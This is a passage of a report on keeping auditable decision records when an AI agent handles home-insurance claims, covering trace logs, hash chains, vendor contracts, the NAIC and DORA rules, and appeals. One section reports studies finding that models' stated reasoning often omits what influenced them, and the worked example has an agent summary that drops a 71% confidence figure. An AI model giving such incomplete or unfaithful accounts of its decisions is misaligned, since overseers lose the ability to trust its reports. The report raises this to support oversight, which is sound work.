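If the burst-pipe claim closed in November 2026, the 2004 model would require the insurer to keep the file until the end of 2029, and New Hampshire would require it until the end of 2031. Six months would be too short for a home claim, because a homeowner might not discover until the following winter that the contractor, $1,800 short, had left a wet wall in place.

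### The decision record for the burst pipe

Suppose the agent handled the claim on 9 November 2026 and an adjuster approved its proposal that afternoon. A fairly complete record would contain the following.

| Field | Entry for this claim |
|---|---|
| Case and trace identifiers | Claim HO-4417; trace 7c1e0a94… |
| Time | Claim received 09:12; proposal 09:16; approval 14:05; payment 14:06; letter 14:20 |
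| Agent identity | claims-agent-02, acting under its own identity |
| Model and prompt versions | The language model requested and the one that answered; instructions, version 31 |
| Policy wording in force | Home policy, 2025 edition, with one amendment; the mould exclusion is clause 4(c) |
| Documents retrieved | Six photographs, the homeowner's description and the claims manual's page on mould, with a copy of each |
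| Tool calls and responses | Policy database: in force. Photo vendor: $8,400, possible mould in photographs 2 and 5. Fraud vendor: 12 out of 100. Payment system: paid after approval |
| Rule that allowed the action | Decision-rights table, version 9: any refusal, and any payment above $4,000, needs prior approval |
| Output | Pay $6,100, which is $8,400 less $1,800 for mould and the $500 deductible |
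| Human views and edits | The adjuster opened the summary and two of the six photographs for just under three minutes, and changed nothing |
| Reasons | The agent's: "long-term mould behind the sink". The adjuster's: "mould, clause 4(c)" |
| Letter sent | The full text, with proof of delivery |

The insurer should save the policy wording that applied on the day the pipe burst. If it stores only a link to the policy, the link may lead to next year's edition with a different exclusion.

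The record needs to list everything that was in the file when the agent made the decision, as well as the documents the agent retrieved. Otherwise a reviewer couldn't see that, for example, a plumber's report was available and the agent never opened it, which might be the most important fact about the decision.

Without the row on human views, nobody could tell a real review from a mere click, though the row may embarrass the insurer. Writing about the AI Act, the privacy professionals' association IAPP similarly argues that an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight, and that a company should be able to name the reviewer and show what that person could decide and when they had to step in. Screen time is only weak evidence of review, because the adjuster might have left the file open for those three minutes without reading it, or might have recognised the problem in ten seconds.

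Each row summarises one or more entries in the log. This is the entry that the insurer's software might write when the photo vendor replies:

```
{
  "entry": 1187203,
  "time": "2026-11-09T09:14:36Z",
  "claim": "HO-4417",
  "trace_id": "7c1e0a94d25b4f6883aa91e6c0d7f512",
  "span_id": "a41f09c2e87b3d56",
  "agent": "claims-agent-02",
  "agent_version": "2026-10-28",
  "action": "execute_tool",
  "tool": "photo_estimate",
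  "tool_version": "7.3",
  "sent": {"photos": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]},
  "received": {"estimate": 8400,
               "possible_mould": [2, 5],
               "mould_confidence": 0.71},
  "allowed_by": "rights-table-9, estimate",
  "previous_hash": "91c4...",
  "hash": "5d0a..."
}
```

The vendor's model detected mould with only 71% confidence. The agent's summary and the letter both left that out. If the insurer had saved only the summary, the file would not have shown that the finding was uncertain.

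### Joining the entries

The agent, the policy check, the approval screen, the payment system and the two vendors each write their own logs. The claim number alone doesn't reliably connect these logs, because the agent may work on the same claim several times and a vendor may never receive the number.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, solves part of this problem. Each request carries a line of text called a header:

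```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0a94d25b4f6883aa91e6c0d7f512-a41f09c2e87b3d56-01
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The next 32 characters are the trace identifier, which stays the same for the whole job. The 16 after that identify the request, so a system receiving it can record what triggered its work. The last two digits show whether the sender may have recorded the request. A system that follows the standard must send the header on with any further requests it makes. If every system also logs the identifiers, a search for "7c1e0a94…" finds all the entries from that run, and the request identifiers can be used to put them in order of cause and effect.

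Traces break easily. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, explains that programs passing messages between systems may drop headers they don't recognise. The insurer can check for this by sending an invented claim through the whole process and looking for its trace identifier in every log.

A trace also normally covers one continuous job. The adjuster approves the payment five hours after the agent proposes it, and the homeowner may phone two weeks later. The approval and the call will probably start new traces, so the approval record should include the proposal's identifier, and the claim number should link everything else.

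Trace Context specifies how to connect entries but not what to call the facts in them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, is developing common names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identity and version, the model the company requested and the model that produced the response. The two models can differ, as in the document's example of a request for "gpt-4" that gets a response from "gpt-4-0613".

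OpenTelemetry records the model's instructions and the messages it received only if a company turns those fields on. With the default settings, an insurer could learn when a model ran and how many tokens it used, but not what input it received. OpenTelemetry's field names also describe software in general, so the insurer has to add its own fields for things like the policy wording and the adjuster's reasons.

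The field names in OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions, one of which replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a search for the new name would miss older records. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice now sends readers to a separate repository for generative AI, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this repository had no official release as of 21 August. An insurer can already use the conventions, but it should save the version number with each entry.

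### Detecting a changed entry

Under NAIC's 2004 model, computer records must be archival, "so as to preclude the alteration of the record". One way to make an alteration visible is to link the entries with hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from data and that change if the data change. Each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

A simplified version uses only the dollar amounts. Each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new amount and dividing by 997.

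| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate, $8,400 | 0 × 31 + 8,400 = 8,400 | 424 |
| 2. Mould deduction, $1,800 | 424 × 31 + 1,800 = 14,944 | 986 |
| 3. Payment, $6,100 | 986 × 31 + 6,100 = 36,666 | 774 |

Suppose someone later changes the deduction in the log to $1,200. The second entry should now have the hash 386, but the log still contains 986. If they replace 986 with 386, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because it should now be 120 but the log contains 774. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry.

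Someone could easily cheat this simplified version by finding another amount that gives the same remainder. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different entries that give the same SHA-256 result.

A dishonest administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash from the changed entry to the end. To guard against this, the insurer can send the latest hash every hour to an outside party, such as its auditor. If the auditor has 774 on file and the insurer's log produces 120, one of the two copies is wrong. Cutting entries off the end would leave the rest of the chain intact, but comparing the log with the outside copy also reveals this.

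Hashes can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the photo vendor returned the wrong estimate, the chain preserves it. Hashes also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the agent paid a claim through a web page that doesn't write to the log, every hash would still match.

The insurer can reduce the risk of missing log entries by having the policy check block each payment until the log confirms that it has saved the entry. It can also compare the log with records that others keep. If the bank made 412 payments yesterday and the log contains 411, someone has to find the payment that wasn't logged. Bills from vendors that charge per request can be used in the same way. Neither comparison finds a missing refusal, so the insurer also has to check each payment against the repair estimate, as the policy check does.

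### Why running the agent again may give another answer

An insurer reconstructs a decision by showing from its records what happened, whereas replaying the decision means running the agent again on the same claim. A replay that also deducts $1,800 shows only that the agent can repeat the decision, not that the decision was sound. Even if the replay deducts nothing, it doesn't change what the homeowner received in November.

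The two runs can differ even if nobody has changed anything. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If it gives "mould" 60% and "stain" 40%, it might write either. The insurer can set the model to always choose the most likely token, or supply a seed, a number that starts the random choices in the same place. But OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

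Some of the remaining variation comes from the hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

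Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave one model the same question 1,000 times, with random choices turned off, and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that server load no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. An insurer could make the same change to a model it runs itself, though the model would be slower. If it rents the model, it usually has to accept what the provider offers.

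The provider may retire the language model, and the fraud vendor adds new claims to its database every day, so a score of 12 in November might be 19 in March. The insurer's software should therefore save each response in full when it arrives, because asking the vendor again in March would return the March score rather than November's.

Saving the responses makes a replay more useful, because the insurer can give the agent the vendors' November replies and run it 100 times. If the agent deducts money for mould in 55 of those runs, the original decision was close to random, and the insurer might want to review similar claims. If it does so in 99, the agent was at least consistent.

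### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost any model will produce reasons when asked. Even when this text is plausible, it may not describe what led to the answer, because the model generates it like any other text, by predicting likely words. Saving it is therefore not a reliable way to record the reason for a decision.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' explanations include what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions and added a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it and belonged in a full account of its reasoning. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations included the hint 25% of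 the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they omitted the hint, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied the internal computations of a smaller model. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

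However, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. An agent that compares three contract clauses may need to write out its steps. Judging whether a patch looks like mould probably doesn't require this, so the explanation for the $1,800 is probably less reliable. Much newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, and the percentages may be different now. But an insurer has no good reason to assume that its agent's explanations are complete unless someone has tested them.

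The insurer may not have the model's original reasoning, because some providers return only a summary of it. Wang also points out that OpenTelemetry's traces don't reveal a model's private reasoning.

The record should still include the agent's explanation, because it shows what the adjuster read before approving the payment. The insurer should label it as the agent's statement and keep it separate from the evidence, because the agent wrote "long-term mould behind the sink" but might have been reacting to the word "musty" in the homeowner's description.

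In most disputes, the actual cause of the agent's decision is not very important. The insurer has to show that the patches were mould and that clause 4(c) applied, and it can do so with photographs and the contract. The cause matters much more if the homeowner suspects discrimination, because an agent that makes more deductions in poor neighbourhoods is unlikely to mention the postcode in its reasons.

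### Changing one fact at a time

An insurer can get some evidence about what caused a decision from counterfactual tests, changing one fact in the claim and rerunning the agent. Results vary between runs, so it has to repeat each test many times. Suppose it runs four versions of the burst-pipe claim 100 times each.

| Version of the claim | Runs with a mould deduction |
|---|---|
| Original | 92 |
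| Photographs retouched to remove the dark patches | 4 |
| The word "musty" deleted from the description | 61 |
| A postcode from a richer neighbourhood | 90 |

The patches clearly mattered, and so did the word "musty", though the agent didn't mention it. The postcode made no measurable difference, since each of the figures near 90 has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. It could still have a smaller effect, and the insurer would need thousands of runs, preferably on many claims, to rule that out.

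EIOPA mentions two techniques, LIME and SHAP, that estimate how much each input affected a model's output. It tells insurers to document the assumptions and limits of such tools. Both techniques are better suited to the fraud score, which probably uses a fixed list of inputs, than to an agent that reads free text and chooses its own steps.

Counterfactual tests are only a partial remedy. They show how the system tends to behave, which may not be what happened in the run at 09:14 on 9 November. They also cover only the facts that somebody thought of changing. If the patches and the word "musty" were each enough to trigger the deduction, removing only one would not change the result, and the insurer might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tests also require the same versions of the agent and the photo model, so the insurer should run them soon after a complaint, before a vendor replaces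 either one.

### Deletion, cost and legal advice

A complete record contains a lot of private information. The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and people can ask them to do so earlier. Companies may keep data that the law requires them to keep or that they need for a legal claim. These exceptions will usually cover the claim file for some years, but are less likely to cover another customer's file that the agent opened by mistake.

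Deleting an entry from the hash chain breaks every link after it. The insurer can avoid this by storing the photographs and other personal data separately and putting only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete the photographs in 2030 without affecting the chain.

A hash can reveal a fact that has few possible values. A fraud score has only about a hundred, so anyone with its hash could hash each possible score and see which one matches. The insurer should append a long random number to the score before hashing it, store that number with the score, and delete both together.

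Storage costs are less of a problem than engineers might expect. W3C warns that recording every request becomes "prohibitively expensive, at load", and monitoring tools often keep only a sample, such as one trace in a hundred. Sampling is reasonable for a busy website, where engineers want to know why pages load slowly, but sampling claims at that rate would leave 99 customers out of 100 without a record.

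An insurer has far fewer claims than a website has requests. If its agent handles 1,000 claims a day on 250 days a year, and each record takes 10 megabytes, the records come to 2.5 terabytes a year, or 10 terabytes over four years. At $25 per terabyte a month, storing all four years would cost $250 a month, about as much as six of the $40 reviews. Monitoring services may charge much more for the same amount of data, which is another reason to store the decision records separately.

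The agent should not have access to the insurer's confidential legal advice. In the United States, a company can usually keep its lawyers' confidential advice out of a court case, a protection called privilege, but it can lose that protection by sharing the advice. If the agent can read a memo from the insurer's lawyers on the weak points of the mould exclusion, its log may quote the memo, and the insurer might then hand over the log with the claim file. Claims staff who need the advice can receive written guidance that the insurer is willing to show to an examiner.

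Insurers probably can't make all their logs privileged by sending them through the legal department, since courts generally don't protect ordinary business records just because a lawyer received a copy. Doing so would also make the records harder for adjusters to find when they need to correct mistakes.

### A record that people can read

A complete log may be too long for anyone to use. The burst-pipe claim took the agent four minutes, but the log might contain 200 entries, several copies of the same policy and a forty-page contractor's report. Under NAIC's 2004 model, an insurer generally has five working days to produce a document that an examiner requests. Handing over 200 entries might meet the deadline without helping the examiner understand the claim.

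The insurer can add a one-page summary that has the same rows as the table for this claim, with each row linked to the log entries that support it. Ordinary software should fill in the summary by copying values from the log. A language model would write more readable prose, but it might leave out the 71%, as the agent did.

To test whether its records are good enough, the insurer could choose 20 closed claims at random each month and give them to an adjuster who has never seen them. The adjuster couldn't ask colleagues or run the agent, and would have an hour per claim to write down what the agent received, who approved the outcome, which clause the approver relied on and what the customer was told. Another person would then compare the answers with the log. If the adjuster can't find the policy wording for three of the 20, the insurer has time to fix the problem before a customer asks which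 wording applied.

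## How can the record be kept whole when vendors are involved?

In the burst-pipe claim, the photo vendor's model flagged possible mould in photographs 2 and 5. Suppose the homeowner asks why it flagged photograph 5 but not photograph 4, which shows the same wall. Nobody at the insurer can answer, because the records that would explain it, if they still exist, are on the vendor's computers. The insurer has to answer for the vendor's part of the decision, so it needs to arrange in advance for the vendor to keep those records and hand them over.

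### The companies behind the burst-pipe claim

The homeowner deals with one company, but six others may have handled the claim.

| Company | What it knows that the insurer doesn't | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which runs the language model | Which build of the model answered, and any instructions or filters the provider added | It deletes its logs after 30 days, or retires the model |
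| Agent platform, the software that runs the agent's steps | Which steps failed and ran again, and what text it cut to fit the model's limits | An update changes how it shortens long documents |
| Photo estimator | The price list behind the $8,400, and how far it shrank the photographs | It replaces its model without telling anyone |
| Fraud scorer | Which earlier claims, some from other insurers, affected the score | It returns "12" with no version or date |
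| Cloud host, which stores the insurer's files | Which administrators opened or deleted them | The insurer never turned on the access log |
| Outside claims administrator, if a contractor employs the adjusters | What the adjuster and the homeowner said on the phone | The notes stay in its system when the contract ends |

These vendors may use other companies. The photo estimator might send unclear pictures to a subcontractor whose staff mark the damage by hand. If nobody listed that subcontractor, the insurer could tell an examiner that software found the mould when a person did.

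A missing version number can be expensive. In the mould case, the version number let the insurer limit its recheck to 520 claims, at a cost of $20,800. Without it, the insurer wouldn't have known when the fault began and might have had to recheck a whole year of mould deductions. At nine a day, that is about 3,300 claims, which would cost about $131,000 to recheck.

Some faults arise between two vendors. Suppose the agent platform shrinks the photographs to save time, and the photo model then mistakes a blurred stain for mould. Each company's log shows its own software working normally. NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) records that Eric Ellsworth, of the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook, told state regulators in July 2026 that the consumer often bears the consequences when a problem crosses the boundary between third parties.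 He also asked about joint testing and a fallback plan. An insurer that keeps both the photographs the homeowner uploaded and the versions it sent on can at least see that they differ.

### What to ask for in the contract

The cheapest improvement is a fuller reply. Instead of a bare 12, the fraud vendor could return this:

```
{
  "score": 12,
  "scale": "0 to 100, higher is more suspicious",
  "model_version": "5.2.1",
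  "data_as_of": "2026-11-08",
  "input_hash": "e07b...",
  "trace_id": "7c1e0a94d25b4f6883aa91e6c0d7f512",
  "response_id": "fs-90311864"
}
```

The trace identifier connects the reply to the rest of the claim, and the response identifier lets the vendor find its log entry. The vendor computes the input hash from what it received. If one of six photographs failed to upload, the photo vendor's hash wouldn't match the insurer's, and the insurer would know the estimate was based on only five.

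The vendor should keep the matching log entry for as long as somebody can dispute the decision. Under the NAIC's 2004 model rule on claim files, that would be until the end of 2029 for this claim, and longer if there is a lawsuit. The contract therefore needs to require the vendor to preserve everything about a claim within a day of the insurer reporting a dispute. It also needs a deadline for producing records that lets the insurer meet its own deadlines, which might be five working days to answer an examiner.

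A requirement to give notice of changes is harder to write. A vendor might consider its new photo model a minor improvement, and the insurer might then hear from 340 homeowners that the change was not minor. The two could agree to test each update on the same 1,000 old photographs and treat it as material if more than ten results change. The vendor would then give 30 days' notice of any material change and keep the old version available for another 90 days, which would also let the insurer go back to it if the new one proved faulty.

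The insurer should also check for changes itself. Every night it could send the photo vendor the same 50 pictures of old water stains and compare the replies with the previous night's. If a new version misreads one such stain in ten, the chance that at least one reply changes is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. In the mould case, this test would probably have revealed the fault on the first night instead of in the eighth week. Some vendors' terms forbid automated testing, so the contract has to allow it.

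The other terms matter mainly when something has gone wrong. The insurer needs the right to audit the vendor or send an auditor, and the vendor's help when a regulator asks questions. It should be able to suspend the service at once without paying a penalty, because a penalty may make a manager hesitate to stop a faulty model. Before closing the account at the end of the contract, the vendor should hand over the insurer's records in a format that other software can read. The vendor should also name its subcontractors, and these duties should apply to them too.

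A large insurer can probably get most of this from a small photo vendor, but a small insurer won't get it from a cloud host. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to get than other controls, according to the NAIC minutes. There has been some progress. Jane Tran of Sixfold, which sells AI to underwriters, said a year earlier that a customer's contract now included compliance with the NAIC's bulletin on AI (NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025)). She also said insurers were still working out what to expect of third parties.

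### The model provider's standard terms

Insurers have the least room to negotiate with the companies that supply language models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic said their standard API services normally deleted customers' requests and the models' answers within about 30 days, with exceptions such as legal obligations and suspected misuse. Some customers could arrange for the provider to keep nothing. If the 30-day limit applied to the burst-pipe claim, the provider would delete its copy by about 9 December 2026, roughly three years before the insurer could discard the file.

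Quick deletion benefits the homeowner, whose address and photographs don't remain on another company's computers. An insurer that asked the provider to keep everything would preserve the record but leave the homeowner's personal data with the provider until 2029.

Both providers let customers request a dated version of a model, which prevents some unannounced changes, but they also retire old versions. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That is enough time to test a replacement, but a homeowner may complain the following winter about a decision made by a model that customers can no longer run. In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. An old model could still exist when a dispute arises, but the promise gives an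 insurer no right to use it.

### Keeping a copy of everything sent and received

The insurer can avoid much of this dependence by saving a full copy of every request it sends to a vendor and every reply. It needs no permission to do this unless a contract restricts storage. The copies show which photographs the insurer sent, what the agent asked, what the vendor returned and when. They are enough to establish what information the agent and the adjuster had, even if the vendor deletes its logs or goes bankrupt.

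The copy doesn't show what the reply was based on. It contains the score of 12 but not the earlier claims that produced it, and the $8,400 but not the plasterboard price in the vendor's list. It also lacks the version of the vendor's model if the vendor doesn't supply it.

The insurer's record may also miss whole conversations. Many agent platforms run on their vendor's computers and call the language model from there, so the insurer receives the finished proposal but not the dozens of exchanges between the vendor and the model provider that led to it. An insurer can require the platform to send all its calls through a gateway that the insurer controls, or to deliver a full copy of them each day. The gateway provides better evidence, because a copy made by the platform contains only what the platform's software saved. An outside claims administrator that uses its own AI tools creates the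 same gap, so its contract needs the same clause.

### What vendors have to protect

Vendors have good reasons to refuse full access. If a vendor explained each fraud score in detail, it would teach fraudsters how to get a low one, and the scoring model may be most of the company's value. The vendor's logs may also include other insurers' customers, because a homeowner's score can depend on a claim that someone else made at the same address. And if 200 insurers each send their own auditors, 200 more groups have access to the vendor's systems.

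**Escrow** deals with some of this. The vendor deposits a copy of each model version with a neutral company, which releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as bankruptcy or a court order. This could work for the photo model if the deposit includes the price list and someone occasionally checks that the copy runs. It is unlikely to work for a leading language model, which is too valuable for its owner to hand over and needs expensive hardware.

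In an independent audit, one firm inspects the vendor, and all the vendor's customers rely on the report. This protects the vendor's secrets and saves money, but such reports usually describe whether controls worked over a period. A report might confirm that the vendor tests each update but contain nothing about photograph 5.

Sealed logs are more useful for a single disputed claim. With each reply, the photo vendor sends a detailed record of how its model reached the result, encrypted so that the insurer can store it but not read it. A neutral company holds the key. If the homeowner disputes the mould finding, an expert bound to secrecy opens that one record and reports on it. The vendor can't delete the record because the insurer has it, and the insurer learns nothing about the other 519 claims. A vendor could still fill the sealed records with useless data, so the expert should open a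 few at random each year. This arrangement takes some engineering and doesn't seem to be a standard product, but it uses only ordinary technology.

If a vendor refuses all of these, the insurer can still use its product for work that can't hurt anyone much. The insurer could use a bare score to choose which claims an adjuster looks at first, but it shouldn't use the score as a reason to hold up a payment.

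### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) helps an insurer in Cologne in these negotiations. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, most insurers and other financial firms, and it covers digital and data services that outside companies provide on an ongoing basis. That probably includes the services of the model provider, the agent platform, both scoring vendors and the cloud host.

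Article 28 requires the insurer to keep a register of all its contracts for such services and to give the register to the supervisor on request. The register must distinguish services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the insurer's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. Paying claims very likely counts. For these functions, the insurer must also use the standard forms to report important subcontractors further down the chain, so the register might include the people who mark damage by hand. The insurer must also have a plan for leaving the vendor without disrupting its business.

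Article 30 requires every vendor contract to say where the vendor processes data, whether it may subcontract important services, and how the insurer gets its data back if the vendor fails or the contract ends. The vendor must also cooperate with supervisors. Contracts for critical or important functions must also require the vendor to report developments that could materially affect the service, provide a transition period on exit, and give the insurer and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. If an audit would affect the vendor's other customers, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance, which could be a shared audit.

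DORA gives the insurer most of the terms it needs for audit and exit, and a vendor that wants European insurers as customers can't easily refuse them. But legislators designed it to keep financial firms running when their technology fails, and a system can give wrong answers without an outage. DORA doesn't require a version number or a trace identifier with each reply. A fraud scorer could comply with every clause and still return only the number 12, so the Cologne insurer has to negotiate those details itself.

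### The NAIC's framework for vendors

US insurers have no equivalent law to rely on, and the NAIC bulletin only advises them to seek such terms where they are available. Regulators also struggle to learn about vendors' products because they usually get their information from insurers, who may not have it. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, said his state receives 7,000 property and casualty rate filings and that insurers don't have the details of their vendors' data and models.

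The NAIC's Third-Party Data and Models Working Group has tried to give regulators direct access to vendors. Its first draft, *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), would have required vendors to register before insurers could use their products for pricing, underwriting, claims, fraud detection and other work that directly affects customers. Vendors would also have had to report material changes and give regulators change logs and audit trails on request. The draft would have covered both scoring vendors in the burst-pipe claim.

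In *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure*, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) objected on behalf of the American Council of Life Insurers that a compulsory framework was unnecessary because the bulletin already gives guidance on third parties. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records that by March the working group had agreed to begin with a registry for pricing and underwriting. In the version NAIC (2026) released in July, registration is voluntary and covers only property and casualty insurance. Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the group, said that later phases could cover claims handling and fraud detection.

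Under the July draft, a vendor would register once with the NAIC, describe how it governs its models and data, and list the insurers it supplies. It would promise to answer regulators by set deadlines. Each year a senior leader would certify that the vendor's controls work and that its products comply with insurance law in the states where insurers use them. The vendor would also report material changes when they happen. Insurers would still have to test the products themselves, and their vendor contracts would have to give them and regulators access to information about the models.

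Calling registration "voluntary" is a little misleading, because a state could forbid insurers to use the data or models of a vendor that doesn't cooperate. Kristen Abbott of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association questioned whether registration would really be optional, and said insurers shouldn't lose valuable tools because a vendor stays out. Erica Eversman, who runs a consumer education group on car insurance and repairs, asked in July why registration shouldn't be compulsory if it is good for regulators and insurers.

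The vendors' best objection is to the yearly certificate. Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which analyses properties for insurers, supported most of the draft, including direct filing with regulators. But he said a vendor can't certify compliance in every state when the insurer decides how to use the score. Verisk, a large supplier of insurance data, made the same point. They seem to be right, because the photo vendor can promise that its model finds mould correctly in 94% of tests, but not that the insurer's agent will read clause 4(c) properly. A certificate covering only the product as delivered would be narrower and more accurate.

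The American InsurTech Council objected to the registry itself, calling it a new bureaucracy that would publicly show which vendors each insurer uses. McKenney and Nevada's Gennady Stolyarov replied that this information is already public for pricing and underwriting. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies argued that the framework duplicates existing rules, and said its members hadn't reported trouble getting information from vendors. The lack of complaints is hard to reconcile with McKenney's experience, unless insurers rarely ask for the details regulators want.

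Confidentiality is a more serious problem. The NAIC would share a vendor's secrets only with states that can legally protect them, and some states would need new laws first. The law firm Carlton Fields notes that voluntary registration might fall outside regulators' power to examine companies, and so outside the confidentiality rules that come with that power. A central store of vendors' secrets would also be an attractive target for attackers. The NAIC had a cybersecurity incident a few weeks before its August meeting, though that concerned a different discussion.

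The framework was still a draft when the working group heard these comments on 12 August. Lapham hoped to have it ready for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting, and NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) lists a session there on 16 November. Adoption would do little to help the burst-pipe homeowner, because the framework's first phase doesn't cover claims.

### When many insurers depend on one vendor

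Imsirovic suggested that an insurer assess each vendor on visibility, control and portability. Visibility means the insurer understands how the system behaves. Control means it can test and challenge the system, is told about important changes, and can intervene. Portability means it could replace the system even after important work depends on it.

For the photo estimator, better replies and the nightly test provide some visibility, and the contract provides some control. Portability is the hardest to secure. A new vendor's model might price the same damage at $7,600 instead of $8,400, and the insurer would have to repeat the tests that earned the agent its payment limit. Sending one claim in twenty to a second vendor all year would cost a little more but keep a tested replacement ready. An insurer may need the replacement for reasons unrelated to quality. According to the NAIC minutes,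 Jim DeMarco of Microsoft gave regulators the example of a model that could no longer be exported outside the United States.

Imsirovic's larger worry was that many insurers may rely on the same vendor, model or cloud host, while each sees only its own dependence. Suppose 25 insurers of the same size use the photo model that misclassified old stains as mould. If each underpays 340 customers by an average of $1,200, 8,500 customers lose a total of $10.2 million. The first insurer noticed the problem because it had eleven "not mould" overrides in a week. An insurer a tenth of its size might have had only one and missed the problem.

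The vendor is the only company that could see all of these complaints together, so its contracts should require it to tell every customer when one customer confirms a fault. The NAIC's registry could also help. If it listed the insurers that use each model, a regulator who learned of the fault could contact the other 24. That list won't exist for a photo model used in claims until a later phase.

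A second photo vendor may protect an insurer less than it expects, because both vendors might run on the same cloud host or build on the same underlying model. DORA requires insurers to consider this kind of concentration before they sign a contract for a critical or important function. It also lets European authorities directly oversee the providers the financial sector depends on most. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is language models. If one of those models failed for a day, the insurers that use it would all need extra adjusters at once, and many would call the same outside firms.

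## How can a policyholder, a court or an examiner challenge a decision?

The homeowner can dispute the missing $1,800 at little expense, but usually sees only the insurer's letter and their own policy. A court can order the insurer to hand over its logs, though few people would hire a lawyer over $1,800. A state examiner can inspect thousands of claims without waiting for a complaint. However, US regulators have drafted questions about AI that cover an insurer's systems as a whole, and none is a request for the record of a single decision.

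### What the homeowner can ask for

To challenge a deduction, the homeowner needs to know that the insurer made it, know why, and be able to reach somebody who can change it. A letter that says "we deducted $1,800 because photographs 2 and 5 show mould, which clause 4(c) excludes" lets them dispute the photographs, the clause and the amount, while "we have adjusted your payment in line with your policy" gives them nothing specific to dispute. The NAIC's 1997 model regulation requires an insurer to cite the exclusion behind a refusal, but not to explain how it identified the mould or disclose whether software did so.

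Reaching the right person may be harder. In June 2026, Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, described a "nobody home" issue, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026), in which responsibility is split between departments and vendors and the customer can't find anyone who knows the system well enough to solve the problem. Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, replied that Colorado's SB 26-189 requires companies to name a trained person with authority to override important automated decisions, and suggested it as a model. In the burst-pipe claim, that person could be the second adjuster, if the phone number in the letter reaches him.

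The homeowner can also ask for documents. California's standard fire insurance policy, which is set out in statute, gives policyholders the right to copies of claim-related documents within 15 days of asking. These include repair estimates, third parties' findings and the insurer's calculations of the loss. The photo vendor's $8,400 estimate would very likely qualify. The agent's instructions and the record of the adjuster's screen time probably wouldn't, because they aren't about the value of the damage.

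If the insurer won't change its mind, the homeowner has several places to go.

| Route | Cost to the homeowner | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| State insurance department | Free | Can make the insurer respond and enforce claims rules, but generally won't decide whether a patch is mould |
| Appraisal under the policy | Their own appraiser and half the umpire's fee | Usually settles the amount of damage, not whether an exclusion applies |
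| Small-claims court | A filing fee | A maximum claim, which is $10,000 in Wisconsin |
| Germany's insurance ombudsman | Free | Can bind member insurers only up to €10,000 |
| Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service | Free | The insurer normally gets eight weeks to answer the complaint first |

In an appraisal, the homeowner and the insurer each choose an appraiser. If the appraisers disagree, an umpire decides. If the homeowner's share of the cost were $900, that would be half of what they hoped to recover.

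An ombudsman is better suited to a dispute of this size. The British service decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances, and its final decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it. An ombudsman can review the six photographs and clause 4(c) without knowing how the agent reached $1,800. A homeowner in Wisconsin has no equivalent service and would probably complain to the insurance department first, then go to small-claims court.

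### Appeals against refusals of medical care

Patients in the United States have stronger rights than homeowners. Suppose an employer's health plan refuses a knee scan because its AI agent found no record of physiotherapy. Under federal rules for employee benefits, the refusal must give the specific reason and the part of the plan it is based on. If the plan relied on an internal guideline, the patient must be able to get a copy.

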